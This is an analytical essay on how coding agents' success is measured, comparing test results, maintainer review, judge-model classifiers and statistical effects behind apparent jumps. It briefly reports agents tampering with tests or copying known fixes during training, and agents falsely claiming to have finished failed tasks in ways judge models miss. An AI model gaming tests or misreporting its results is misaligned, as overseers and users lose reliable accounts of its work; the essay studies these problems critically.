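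An agent can also pass the tests without solving the problem. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes coding agents that, during training, looked up the original fix online or tampered with the tests. After the team added a filter for badly specified tasks and a monitor for cheating, the share of problems resolved by such tricks fell from 29% to under 1% across three versions of SWE-bench, while the share resolved honestly rose from 40% to 61%. If both figures are shares of all attempts, the overall pass rate fell from about 69% to 61%, and a chart of test results alone would have shown the model getting worse.

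### Would a maintainer merge it?

METR has compared test results with human review twice. Its *Research Update*, from August 2025, used 18 issues from two large open-source projects. Each issue had taken the projects' maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted the issues without seeing the tests. It passed all the tests in 38% of attempts, with a margin of error of 19 points.

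The researchers then reviewed 15 of the agent's submissions by hand and found that none was ready to merge. Four had passed the tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had formatting problems, three had poor documentation, and one still got the core function wrong. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to make each of these four mergeable, about a third of the time the original work took.

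Four patches is a small sample, and the reviewers were METR staff, not the projects' maintainers. Both projects also have stricter standards than most software. Missing documentation is a problem in a library with hundreds of contributors but hardly matters in a script that someone will run once.

METR (2026) fixed some of these problems in a larger study published in March. Four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches that five models had written for 95 issues. They also reviewed 47 patches by human engineers that the projects had merged years before, and they didn't know which patches came from AI. They accepted only 68% of the human patches. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate scores 50%.

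After this adjustment, the maintainers' rate was still 24 points below the test-based rate on average. About half the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

A chart based on tests would also put the gain at a different release, Claude Opus 4, than a chart based on maintainers' decisions, which would put it at Claude Sonnet 4.5. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4, the number of patches that passed the tests rose from 51 to 60, but the share that maintainers would merge barely changed. Many patches had gone from failing the tests to passing them with code the maintainers thought was bad. From Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5, the number passing the tests hardly moved (60 to 63), and the improvement was mostly in code quality. Differences of a few patches could easily be chance, though.

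Evidence about the longer trend is weaker. The maintainers' rate rose about 10 points a year more slowly than the test-based rate, but the difference is only borderline significant. Among models that were the best of their time, it shrinks to 4 points, with a very large margin of error. The difference in level is clearer. Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of about 50 minutes by the tests and about 8 minutes by the maintainers' decisions.

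Sonnet 4.5 was the newest model in the study and is the oldest on Anthropic's chart, so these results can't show whether the later models write code that maintainers would accept. METR also doesn't claim that the gap is a fundamental limit. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, while a human contributor can usually revise a rejected patch.

Some newer benchmarks include maintainers' standards in their scoring. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes 150 tasks developed with more than 20 open-source maintainers. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, each task has "blocker" criteria, and a solution scores zero if it fails any of them, because a maintainer would not merge it. Cognition, which sells a coding agent, claims that FrontierCode has 81% fewer false positives than SWE-Bench Pro, an older benchmark.

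### Judged and verified success

Live sessions usually have no maintainer or ready-made tests. Anthropic's study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions instead used three model-based classifiers that read the transcript. The first labeled whether the person succeeded, partially succeeded, failed or had no clear goal. The second scored the evidence of success, with a top score of 5 for "multiple hard signals" such as a matching commit, passing tests or explicit confirmation from the user. The third scored the evidence of failure, such as errors, repeated attempts or a frustrated user.

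A session is a verified success if the first classifier chose "succeeded" and the second found at least one hard signal. The researchers left out the 8% or so of sessions with no clear goal. The results depend heavily on which measure a reader picks:

| User's apparent expertise | Verified success | At least partial success |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | 15% | 77% |
| Intermediate or above | 28–33% | 91–92% |

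The two columns are about 60 points apart, although they cover the same sessions with the same agent. The looser measure counts partial successes and doesn't require evidence, and these figures don't show how much each difference contributes to the gap.

The gap between groups also depends on the measure of success. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, and everyone else 29%. On the looser measure, the figures were 89% and 88%.

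Verified success leaves out people who got what they wanted and closed the window. Someone who asks how a payment system works and gets a good explanation may leave no commit, no test result and no thanks. Managers had the highest verified success rate of any large occupation, and Anthropic suspects this is partly because they are more likely to tell Claude when they are satisfied. The evidence can also overstate success, because a commit only shows that somebody saved the code.

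The main limitation, which Anthropic acknowledges, is that it doesn't observe users' real outcomes, such as whether they used the code or threw it away. It also can't ask users whether they got what they wanted.

In Anthropic's June chart, a task counts as completed only if there were no corrections, but hard evidence isn't required, so the 76% for open-ended tasks can't be compared with either column of the table.

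### When the judge is wrong

A judge model can make two kinds of mistake. Its sensitivity is the share of real successes that it passes, and its false-pass rate is the share of failures that it passes. If s is the true success rate, the chart will show:

observed rate = s × sensitivity + (1 − s) × false-pass rate

If an agent succeeds half the time, and the judge passes 95% of its successes and 10% of its failures, the observed success rate is 47.5% + 5% = 52.5%, close to the true 50%. If the judge instead passes 30% of the failures, the observed rate rises to 62.5%, although the agent is no better.

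The effect is larger when there are more failures to let through. With the same judge, it looks like this for three task classes:

| True success rate | Observed, 10% false passes | Observed, 30% false passes | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 31% | 46% | 15 points |
| 50% | 52.5% | 62.5% | 10 points |
| 90% | 86.5% | 88.5% | 2 points |

A more lenient judge raises the measured completion rate most for the hardest class of tasks and barely changes it for the easiest. Anthropic's chart has the same pattern, so the open-ended line's larger rise is not by itself evidence against judge error.

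The size of the rise is better evidence. Anyone who knows the judge's error rates can run the formula backwards:

s = (observed rate − false-pass rate) / (sensitivity − false-pass rate)

*Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges that miss defects in commercial agents, argues for this kind of correction, which adjusts the reported quality by the measured miss rate instead of listing the miss rate beside it. The invented error rates above illustrate the size of the effect on Anthropic's chart. With 10% false passes, the 26% on open-ended tasks in November would correspond to a true rate of 19%. If the true rate had stayed at 19%, the judge would have had to pass about 72% of all failures to produce the 76% reported in May, which is hard to believe of any usable judge.

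Suppose instead that the false-pass rate rose from 10% to 30% over those months. The true rate in May would then be 71%, a gain of 52 points, which is about what the chart shows. The judge inflates the first and last scores by similar amounts because by May it is more lenient but there are fewer failures for it to pass by mistake. Judge error is therefore a poor explanation for the whole 50-point gain, but a much better one for a 10-point jump at a single release, particularly if the company changed its judge at about the same time.

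### More convincing reports

The false-pass rate could also rise even if the judge stays the same, if false claims in newer models' reports are harder to detect. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) studied "false success", where an agent claims to have finished a task it failed. Across 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations, agents claimed success in 45% of failed airline tasks and 48% of failed retail tasks, but in only 3% of failed telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result.

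Five judge models did little better than guessing at telling these false successes from real ones. None scored above 0.65, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Confident closing language made the judges more likely to mark a task as finished, whether or not it was. The best result came from a judge that wasn't shown the agent's last message.

GPT-5.2 claimed success in 13% of its failures, while Qwen3-Max-Thinking did so in 79%. A judge that believed half of these claims and made no other mistakes would wrongly pass about 7% of GPT-5.2's failures and 40% of Qwen3-Max-Thinking's. Changing the model can therefore change the judge's false-pass rate even if the judge stays the same.

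None of this shows that newer models are more misleading. Advani compared models from different companies, not successive versions of one model. The two Claude models in his sample were in the lower half of the range, at 30–35%. A coding session also contains test output that a judge can read, whereas the customer-service judges could not directly see the final database.

A judge's accuracy depends heavily on how much of the agent's work it checks. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, planted faults in the records of a simulated support desk, including four types that left the agent's final reply unchanged. A small judge model that saw only the request and the reply flagged 34% to 76% of these faults, depending on the type, but it flagged the matching faultless runs just as often. When told to check every step, the same model caught all of these faults and raised no false alarms in 100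 clean runs.

Real coding sessions are longer and messier than scripted support-desk sessions. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared judge models with human annotators on 200 samples of coding agents' work. The judges agreed well with people on narrow checks, such as whether the agent had exhausted its computing resources, but struggled to decide whether it had followed its instructions, which required keeping track of everything it did across a long log. Deciding whether a whole session succeeded is much more like deciding whether the agent followed its instructions.

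A hint about the outcome can change a judge model's score even when the judge checks the evidence. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes a case in which an agent correctly sorted 21 files into folders. The judge confirmed that all 21 were in the right place, but it had been told that an expert considered the task a failure. It interpreted one requirement more strictly and scored the work as 45% complete. Praise from a user, such as "perfect, thanks!", might raise a score, though this case doesn't test that.

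### Claude as the judge of Claude

Anthropic's judge belongs to the same family as the models it scores. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that Claude and GPT judges tended to give higher scores to other models from their own family, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. A judge may also score its own family higher because that family's answers are better. To account for this, *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares a judge's scores for its own answers with separate reference judgments of their quality.

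If every model on a chart is a Claude, a judge's constant preference for Claude would raise all the points and have little effect on the rise between them. A preference that changes over time is more of a problem. In *Play Favorites*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured its own answers and the weaker Claude 3 Sonnet hardly did, so replacing an old judge with a new one could add some bias. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges prefer models that behave like themselves. If Opus 4.7 judged every session, it might grade its own more leniently than Sonnet 4.5's. These results mostly concern written answers, and nobody seems to have measured the effect on long coding sessions.

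Anthropic has some evidence that its judges don't automatically favour Claude. Its test of research steps included a bias check, which used moments when the researcher's own choice was already strong. In that check, the Claude judge preferred the model's suggestion only about 20% of the time. But that was a different task, and the judge could see how the session had turned out.

For the larger study of Claude Code users, Anthropic reports that its classifiers agree with a stronger reference model on most sessions, but this agreement won't reveal mistakes that both models make. A good score on a public test of judges wouldn't show that the classifiers are accurate either, since *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) found that such scores are a poor guide to how well a judge predicts developers' preferences. The direct check is to have engineers score a sample of their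 own sessions and compare their verdicts with the classifiers'.

### Users who stop checking

Even with a perfect judge, the June chart's no-corrections rule would have a weakness, because a user who checks less corrects less.

If an agent makes a mistake in 40 of 100 sessions, and a careful engineer who reads all the code catches 30 of them, the chart shows a success rate of 70%. If the agent is no better six months later, but the same engineer has come to trust it, skims the code and catches only 10 of the 40 mistakes, the chart shows 90%.

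The June rule also penalises careful users. If an expert spots a missed edge case and has it fixed, the session would fail under this rule, but it can still end as a verified success in Anthropic's study of 400,000 sessions, which treats catching Claude's errors as a sign of expertise. A session in which the user changed their mind halfway through might also fail, if the judge mistook the new request for a correction.

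One reasonable reply is that Anthropic's engineers are experienced, and if a fix doesn't work, the training jobs crash again, someone notices, and people become more careful. The fall in corrections that Anthropic reports also lasted a year, which is too long to be explained by a brief burst of enthusiasm about one new model.

But a failure that someone discovers on Thursday doesn't change the score of Tuesday's session. The repair may even become a new session and count as a second success. So the reply only works if bad experiences make people check more the next time. Trust can also grow slowly for a year, so a long, steady fall in corrections fits both explanations.

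Some evidence suggests that checking has become harder. By the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and Anthropic says that human review has become a bottleneck. It also found that automatic code review by Claude would have stopped roughly one in three of the bugs that led to earlier claude.ai incidents, so its engineers had let some mistakes through.

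As with judge error, overlooked problems probably can't explain the whole rise. The share of open-ended sessions that failed the rule fell from about 74% in November to 24% in May. If the agent hadn't improved at all, staff would have had to overlook two thirds of the problems they used to catch, which is very unlikely when those problems include crashed training jobs. They could plausibly have overlooked one in ten, which would raise the line by about 7 points.

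Anthropic could count how many changes to its own codebase from "successful" sessions its engineers later reversed or repaired. The June essay does not include this count.

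## How steady improvement can look like a sudden jump

A line on a task-class chart can jump even if the tasks, users and judge stay the same and the new model improves no more than earlier models did. This is because the success rate doesn't rise evenly with ability. It hardly changes while the tasks are far too hard for the agent, rises quickly once the agent starts to manage them, and slows again when few failures are left.

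### The class in the middle moves most

METR's curve shows the effect. In its simplest form, it gives an agent with a 50% time horizon of h this chance of completing a task of length t:

p = h / (h + t)

Suppose one new model triples the horizon from 4 hours to 12, and the next triples it again to 36.

| Task length | 4-hour horizon | 12-hour horizon | 36-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 94% | 98% | 99% |
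| 2 hours | 67% | 86% | 95% |
| 8 hours | 33% | 60% | 82% |
| 40 hours | 9% | 23% | 47% |

The first tripling of h adds 27 points to the success rate on 8-hour tasks but only 4 on 15-minute tasks, even though the odds of success triple on both. Those odds (successes divided by failures) are h/t, so tripling h triples them in every class. They go from 1:2 to 3:2 on 8-hour tasks, which changes the success rate a lot, and from 16:1 to 48:1 on 15-minute tasks, which is hard to see on a chart.

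The second tripling helps the 40-hour class most. So if progress is steady, the biggest gain should shift from easier classes to harder ones over successive releases.

However, the S-curve produces a gradual rise more readily than a sudden jump. If the horizon doubles with each release, starting from half an hour, success on 8-hour tasks goes from 6% to 11%, 20%, 33%, 50%, 67% and 80%. Each doubling adds at most 17 points to a class of tasks, and the largest rises follow others nearly as large. So the curve explains why one class rises more than its neighbours at the same release. It explains less well why that class rises far more than at the previous release, unless the new model brings as much progress as two or three ordinary ones.

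The size of a jump also depends on how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. On METR's software tasks, each doubling of task length divides the odds of success by about 1.8, according to *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025). The simple formula divides them by 2, so it is a fair approximation there. The odds fall faster on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, and barely fall on questions about videos, whose difficulty depends little on the video's length. If each doubling of length divided the odds by 4, doubling the horizon could raise a class's success rate by up to 33 percentage points.

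### Small errors over many steps

Compounding can produce larger jumps. Suppose a task takes n steps, the agent gets each step right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the result. The chance of completing the task is then pⁿ. The table compares a model that gets 98% of steps right with one that gets 99.5% right.

| Steps in the task | 98% per step | 99.5% per step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 95% |
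| 50 | 36% | 78% |
| 150 | 5% | 47% |

A test of single steps would show a gain of 1.5 points, but the same improvement adds more than 40 points on tasks of 50 or 150 steps.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearranged the formula to find the number of steps H that a model can complete with success rate s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model that gets each step right 98% of the time can complete a task of about 34 steps half the time. Raising its accuracy by one point, to 99%, doubles that length to 69 steps. The next doubling, to 138 steps, takes only half a point. Progress can therefore appear to slow on a benchmark of short tasks while the length of task a model can finish keeps doubling.

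The formula assumes that accuracy is the same at every step and that the model never corrects a mistake. Sinha and colleagues tested the first assumption with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a list of five-letter words, each with a number, then named one word per turn and asked the model to add that word's number to a running total. All but the two smallest models got the first step right almost every time. Even so, the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. If its accuracy had stayed at 99% per step, reaching that point would have taken 69 turns.

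Accuracy fell as the task went on, partly because the models' earlier mistakes led to more mistakes. When the researchers planted wrong answers in the record of earlier turns, models made more errors at turn 100, and the error rate rose with the number of wrong answers planted. Increasing model size reduced the effect of a long record but not the effect of the errors in it. Earlier mistakes did not affect the versions of the Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering.

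When models had to do many steps in one turn with a required success rate of 80%, GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet 432, while DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, answering without written reasoning, managed no more than six. These are models from 2025, and adding numbers is much simpler than repairing software. Sinha and colleagues regard success on their task as necessary for long real-world work but not sufficient. Still, the experiment identifies one way a new model could do much better on long tasks but hardly any better on short ones, which is to stop repeating its own mistakes. The resulting jump would be a real change in what the model can do, even though a test of single steps would barely detect it.

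### Do agents fail at a constant rate?

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, the Oxford researcher Toby Ord applied compounding to METR's results. He proposed that an agent has a fixed chance of failing for each minute a task would take a person. Its success rate would then fall exponentially as tasks get longer. An agent with a half-life of two hours would complete half of all two-hour tasks, a quarter of four-hour tasks and an eighth of six-hour tasks. Ord suggested that this happens because a long task is a chain of smaller ones, the agent must succeed at all of them, and it rarely recovers from a mistake.

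If agents failed at a constant rate throughout a task, their 80% time horizon would be about a third of their 50% horizon. In METR's measurements it is only a quarter to a sixth, so agents fail more often on short tasks than a constant rate would suggest.

Hamilton (2026) reanalysed the data with a more flexible formula, the Weibull distribution, which engineers use for the lifetimes of machine parts:

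chance of success = e^(−(λt)^k)

Here λ sets the overall failure rate and k sets how that rate changes during a task. If k is 1, the rate is constant and the formula reduces to Ord's. If k is below 1, the rate falls as the agent gets further into the task. Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every model, and mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones. For people it was about 0.37. Better models had a lower λ, but their k was no closer to the human value.

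Because of these results, Ord gave up the constant rate in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Agents do better than his original model predicted on tasks well beyond their 50% horizon. It is less clear which curve should replace it. Hamilton's formula fits the data about as well as METR's, but the two give different success rates for very short and very long tasks. By Ord's comparison, the task length at which an agent succeeds 99% of the time differs by a factor of twenty between them.

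A falling failure rate also doesn't prove that agents become more reliable as they work through a task. Ord noted in his first paper that a mixture of easy and hard tasks gives the same pattern. Suppose that at each step, 1% of the surviving attempts fail on half the tasks and 10% fail on the other half. After 10 steps, 63% of all attempts survive. At a constant failure rate, 39% would survive 20 steps, but 47% do, because most attempts at the hard tasks have already failed and the remaining attempts are mainly at easy ones.

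### Building on the agent's own code

*Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) tested compounding on much more realistic work. Its benchmark has 69 tasks, each a chain of 5 to 15 requests on one codebase. In one task, the agent has to write an interpreter, a program that runs code, for version 5.1 of the Lua language and then upgrade it through version 5.5. The agent gets two to four hours for each request and starts from whatever code it wrote for the previous one. It solves a task only if it passes every step in the chain.

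Claude Opus 5.5, running in Claude Code, did best, passing 56.8% of individual steps and solving 18.5% of tasks. The gap between the two figures is smaller than simple compounding would produce. If every step had an independent 56.8% chance of success, Opus 5.5 would have solved only about 2% of tasks, given their actual lengths.

Runs that get through the early steps fail less often afterward than a constant failure rate would predict. In the first fifth of the steps, 54.7% of Opus 5.5's runs had passed everything so far, and in the last fifth 19.2% still had. In a five-step task, a constant failure rate that left 55% of runs after the first step would leave about 5% after the fifth. Opus 5.5's runs instead survived each later fifth of a task about 77% of the time on average. All nine models lost the most runs early, but that alone is weak evidence, because a constant failure rate also removes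 the most runs at the start, when the most remain.

Successes and failures also came in clusters. Across all the models, agents passed 70.2% of the steps that followed a pass and only 14.1% of those that followed a failure. Some of this gap arises because earlier mistakes cause later failures, since each later step starts from the agent's own code and most of its tests recheck earlier behaviour. Some of it comes from mixing easy tasks with hard ones and strong models with weak ones. To separate these causes, Zeng and colleagues would also need to run each step from a correct starting point, which they leave for later work.

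*EvoCode-Bench* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison on 26 tasks with 5 to 15 rounds each. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 78.9% of rounds when it started from a correct solution to the earlier rounds. When it had to build on its own code, and a failure ended the attempt, it earned 44.0% of the available credit. This second score counts a round as passed if any of four attempts reached and passed it.

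Stopping at the first failure would create a gap even if the agent's own bad code did not contribute to it. If Opus 4.6 passed each round of a nine-round task 78.9% of the time, one attempt would earn about 37% of the credit on average. The best of four attempts would earn 74% if their failures were unrelated, but 37% if all four always failed at the same place. The real score is between these two figures, so stopping at the first failure could be enough to explain it.

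Compounding therefore helps explain why success rates on long tasks lag behind those on short ones and then catch up quickly, but pⁿ is a poor way to calculate how much they will change. It assumes that failures are spread evenly across tasks, when in practice they are concentrated in some of them.

### When only the last obstacle counts

Most success rates give no credit for nearly finishing. In the optimisation tasks in *Multi-step SWE*, for example, the agent must make a piece of software faster without changing its output, and it passes a step only if its speedup exceeds that of a reference solution. In 88.2% of the failed optimisation steps, the output was correct but the code wasn't fast enough. Half of all submissions with correct output made the code at least 3.7 times faster. If the reference solution makes the code 4 times faster, models that reach speedups of 2, 3 and 3.9 all score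 zero, and one that reaches 4.1 passes.

Partial success is also common in ordinary feature work. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models a series of requests on the same code. When a request contained new information, the agent got the new behaviour working on its first response in 77.3% of cases. But 11.4% of the requirements that already worked failed in a later check. When a stage as a whole failed and the agent received a report of what was wrong, it got everything working within two further attempts only 15.4% of the time. Even when it fixed the reported fault, some other requirement was still unmet in 20.9% of cases. Under all-or-nothing scoring, these partial successes get the same score as an empty file.

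Averaging over many tasks normally smooths out such thresholds. If each task has a different last obstacle, agents overcome them at different releases and the line rises gradually. A jump is more likely when many tasks share the same last obstacle. Suppose 40 of 100 open-ended tasks require searching a log that is too long for the agent to handle, and the agent can already do everything else in those tasks. The first model that can handle the log raises the completion rate by 40 percentage points, which is a real gain but comes from one new skill.

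Anthropic's success rule also has a threshold, because a single correction can turn a session into a failure. If corrections occur independently and a session needs m of them on average, the share of sessions that need none is e^(−m). The example below assumes that each new model lowers the average for open-ended sessions by one correction.

| Average corrections per session | Sessions with no corrections | Rise in percentage points |
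|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | 4% | |
| 2.2 | 11% | 7 |
| 1.2 | 30% | 19 |
| 0.2 | 82% | 52 |

Users would notice one fewer correction per session with each new model, but the success rate would jump at the last release. The progress was steady in absolute terms, but the last release was exceptional in proportional terms. It removed five sixths of the remaining corrections, while the first new model removed less than a third. Charting average corrections per session next to the success rate would let readers see both the steady decline and the jump.

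### The argument over "emergent abilities"

AI researchers had a similar dispute about language models a few years earlier. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected tasks, such as multi-digit arithmetic, on which smaller models scored close to chance and larger ones suddenly did well. They called these abilities emergent and argued that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models' results.

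Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps came from the scoring. A sum is usually marked right only if every digit is right, so the chance of success is roughly the chances of getting each digit right, multiplied together. When they measured how far the answers were from the correct ones, the same models improved smoothly. They also found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit.

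Wei and colleagues had already warned in 2022 that exact matching could make gradual gains look like emergence. Wei replied in 2023 that exact matching often measures what people care about, since a sum with one wrong digit is wrong. Later work also suggests that the choice of score doesn't explain every jump. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found that on some tasks, even with continuous scores, models did no better than chance until their error in predicting text fell below a certain level.

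A company that wants to predict what next year's coding agents will do should look for a measure that changes smoothly, such as the number of corrections or the share of steps passed, because a success rate stuck near zero can't be used to predict a rise. The jump in success rate still matters to users. A program with one misplaced bracket may not run at all, and an engineer who has to check and repair every session can't hand over the work. If 82% of sessions suddenly need no correction, that engineer's job changes, even if the underlying progress was gradual.

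The threshold matters less when a person finishes the agent's work. Someone willing to spend ten minutes fixing a nearly complete patch benefits from partial progress long before it appears on the chart.

### The log-odds test

The S-curve gives a rough test of whether one general improvement explains different rises in different classes. The log-odds of a success rate p is ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 at 50%, about 1 at 73%, 2 at 88% and 3 at 95%. On METR's curve, a longer time horizon adds the same amount to the log-odds of every class if the curve is equally steep for all of them. Lines that fan out or converge when plotted as percentages should then run parallel when plotted as log-odds. The idea comes from item response theory, a method for designing exams that assumes each result depends on the difference between a person's ability and a question's difficulty.

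The first column of shifts below uses the approximate readings of Anthropic's chart in *RSI Is the New AGI*, from September 2025 to May 2026. The other two columns use an assumed maximum success rate of 95% or 92% for every class, and divide each success rate by that maximum before calculating the log-odds.

| Task class | Shift with no ceiling | With a 95% ceiling | With a 92% ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
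| Trivial | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| Routine | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| Substantial | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Open-ended | 2.5 | 2.7 | 2.8 |

If there is no ceiling, a uniform gain doesn't fit the chart. A log-odds shift of 1.7 in every class, about the average, would have raised trivial tasks to 96% and open-ended ones to 58%, but the chart shows about 90% and 76%. Rough readings can't explain the difference. Several of the September figures are only upper limits, such as "less than 80 percent" for trivial tasks, but trivial tasks would have had to start at about 42% to match the shift in open-ended ones.

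Completion rates may have a ceiling below 100%, which could exist because the judge wrongly fails some good sessions. The trivial and routine lines both end at about 90%, which is some evidence for a ceiling, because without one the trivial tasks should still be ahead. If the ceiling is 92%, the open-ended line no longer stands out, and the routine line has risen slightly more than the open-ended one.

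This close to a ceiling, though, a small difference in the endpoint changes the test's result a lot. If the routine line ended at 89% instead of 90%, its shift would drop from 2.9 to 2.5, and at 91% it would rise to 3.6. Nobody can read a published graph that precisely. The ceiling might also be lower for open-ended tasks, where success is harder to recognise.

Classes that mix easy and hard tasks cause another problem. Suppose an agent succeeds at half the tasks in a class 50% of the time and at the other half 99% of the time, and its odds then triple on every task. The log-odds rise by 1.1 on each task, but the log-odds of the class's average success rate rise by only 0.9. If the trivial class is mixed like this, its line would lag even if every task's log-odds rose equally. The test can therefore rule out the simplest account, an equal gain with no ceiling and no mixing within classes,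 but it can't show that Claude made special progress on open-ended work.

The size of the open-ended rise gives a somewhat firmer result, because Anthropic published that figure itself. Going from 26% to 76% is a shift of 2.2 in log-odds in six months. Anthropic also reports that the length of task AI models can complete has been doubling roughly every four months, or growing by a factor of 2.8 in six months. On the simple S-curve, that growth would raise a class's success rate from 26% to 50%. METR's slightly flatter curve gives 46%, and Hamilton's formula with k at 0.6 gives 49%. A constant failure rate gives 62%, but Ord has abandoned that assumption.

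By this estimate, the usual pace of progress accounts for a little under half of the 50-point rise. For the simple S-curve to produce the whole rise, the time horizon would have had to grow ninefold, which takes about 13 months at the usual pace. The comparison is loose because Anthropic's open-ended tasks are hard partly because they are vague, not just because they are long. But unless better models raise success on vague tasks much more sharply than on long ones, the rest of the rise must come from faster progress in the models or a change in the sessions themselves.

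## How changes in work, users and tools can produce a jump

Suppose the agent solves 60% of the easier tasks in an open-ended class and 10% of the harder ones. In March a difficult project takes up most of the team's time. By April the project is over, and most tasks in the class are easier ones.

| Month | Share of easier tasks | Share of harder tasks | Success rate for the class |
|---|---|---|---|
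| March | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| April | 80% | 20% | 50% |

The line jumps 30 points with the same model because the tasks that fall into the class have changed. This is called a composition change.

With two kinds of task, the effect is the change in the easier tasks' share times the gap between the two success rates, here 0.6 × 50 = 30 points. If the easier share had risen only from 20% to 30%, the line would have risen 5 points.

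A change in the mix of tasks is unlikely to explain all of the rise in Anthropic's chart, where success on open-ended tasks went from about 26% to 76% in six months. If the agent hadn't improved at all, the tasks classed as open-ended would have had to become about as easy for it as the trivial ones, on which it succeeded less than 80% of the time in September.

A change in the mix of tasks could still explain part of the rise. At the usual pace of progress, the line would have reached about 50%, which leaves 26 points to explain. If the completion rate is 50 points higher for easier open-ended tasks than for harder ones, the share of easier tasks would have to grow by 52 percentage points to account for all 26. That would be a drastic change for one company in half a year. A shift of 10 to 20 percentage points is more plausible, and would add 5 to 10 points to the line.

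### How much the work changes

In Anthropic's study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% between October 2025 and April 2026. The share spent operating software rose from 14% to 21%, and the combined share for writing and data analysis rose from about 10% to 20%. If the success rate for debugging sessions is 20 percentage points lower than for other sessions, a 14-point fall in the share of debugging sessions raises the overall success rate by about 3 points.

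Over the same months, the average session's estimated value rose by 27%, based on Anthropic's estimates of what the work would cost on a freelance marketplace. The value of building tasks rose by about 43%, operating tasks by 34% and fixing tasks by 32%, so the increase doesn't just reflect a move away from debugging. More expensive work is often harder, though price is only a rough guide, since a long mechanical migration would also cost a lot. If the tasks did get harder, that held success rates down, but the rates still rose, both for people in software jobs and for everyone else.

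People also tend to give better models harder work. Anthropic's March 2026 Economic Index report found that people using the Claude.ai chat app chose Opus, the company's most capable class of model at the time, for 34% of software developers' tasks but only 12% of tutors' tasks. For each extra $10 in the usual hourly wage for a task, the share using Opus rose by 1.5 percentage points in the app and 2.8 points among businesses using the API.

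This can hide a real improvement. In the invented example below, the new model is 10 points better at both kinds of task, but users trust it with more of the hard ones.

| Model | Success on easier tasks | Success on harder tasks | Share of easier tasks | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 60% | 10% | 50% | 35% |
| New | 70% | 20% | 20% | 30% |

Overall success falls by 5 points. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. A flat line or a jump on a live-session chart is therefore only weak evidence of whether a model has improved.

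A model release can coincide with changes in who uses an agent and what they use it for. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In a study of agent autonomy published that month, it reported that Claude Code's user base had doubled between January and mid-February. It also suspects that people were returning from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined tasks at work. A chart comparing customers' sessions before and after the release would mix these changes with any effect of the new model.

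### Early users and experienced users

A new model's first users are rarely a random sample. If a company offers its staff early access, the volunteers may be its best engineers or the ones who most want the model to succeed. This may have happened with the model labeled "Mythos Preview (internal access)" on Anthropic's chart. But in March, Anthropic polled 130 employees from across its research teams about their output with the model, so by then access probably extended well beyond a few enthusiasts.

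In the study of 400,000 sessions, novices reached verified success about 15% of the time and everyone else about 30%. At those rates, if the share of novices fell from 40% to 10%, the overall rate would rise from 24% to 28.5%. Few of Anthropic's own engineers are likely to be novices, and success rates differ by only 5 points between intermediate and expert users.

Skill may matter more when the work is difficult. Among sessions that ran into trouble, such as errors or failed tests, Anthropic found verified success in 4% of novices' sessions and 15% of experts'. Novices abandoned 19% of their troubled sessions with no code written, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

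These comparisons match sessions by kind of work, estimated value, month, subject and type of occupation, so differences in the tasks probably explain little of the gap. But a model judged both the users' expertise and the sessions' success from the same transcripts. It rated expertise partly by whether the user tended to correct Claude or the other way round. A session that went well could make its user look more expert, which would exaggerate the gap.

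People can also get better at using an agent. In Anthropic's Economic Index, people who had signed up at least six months earlier succeeded about 5 percentage points more often than newer users. The gap was about 3 points when the researchers compared people doing the same narrow task, and 4 when they also accounted for the model, the country and the type of use. Longtime users may have learned to write better requests, but they may also have been more skilled from the start or have stayed because Claude worked for them. Anthropic can't separate these explanations. Even if learning accounts for the whole gap, it would normally raise the line on a chart by a few points over months, not all at once.

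People also supervise the agent differently as they gain experience. In the autonomy study, new users interrupted Claude Code in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. In nearly a third of interruptions, users supplied corrections or missing technical context. Experienced users could therefore have a lower success rate under the June chart's no-corrections rule, unless they also check less.

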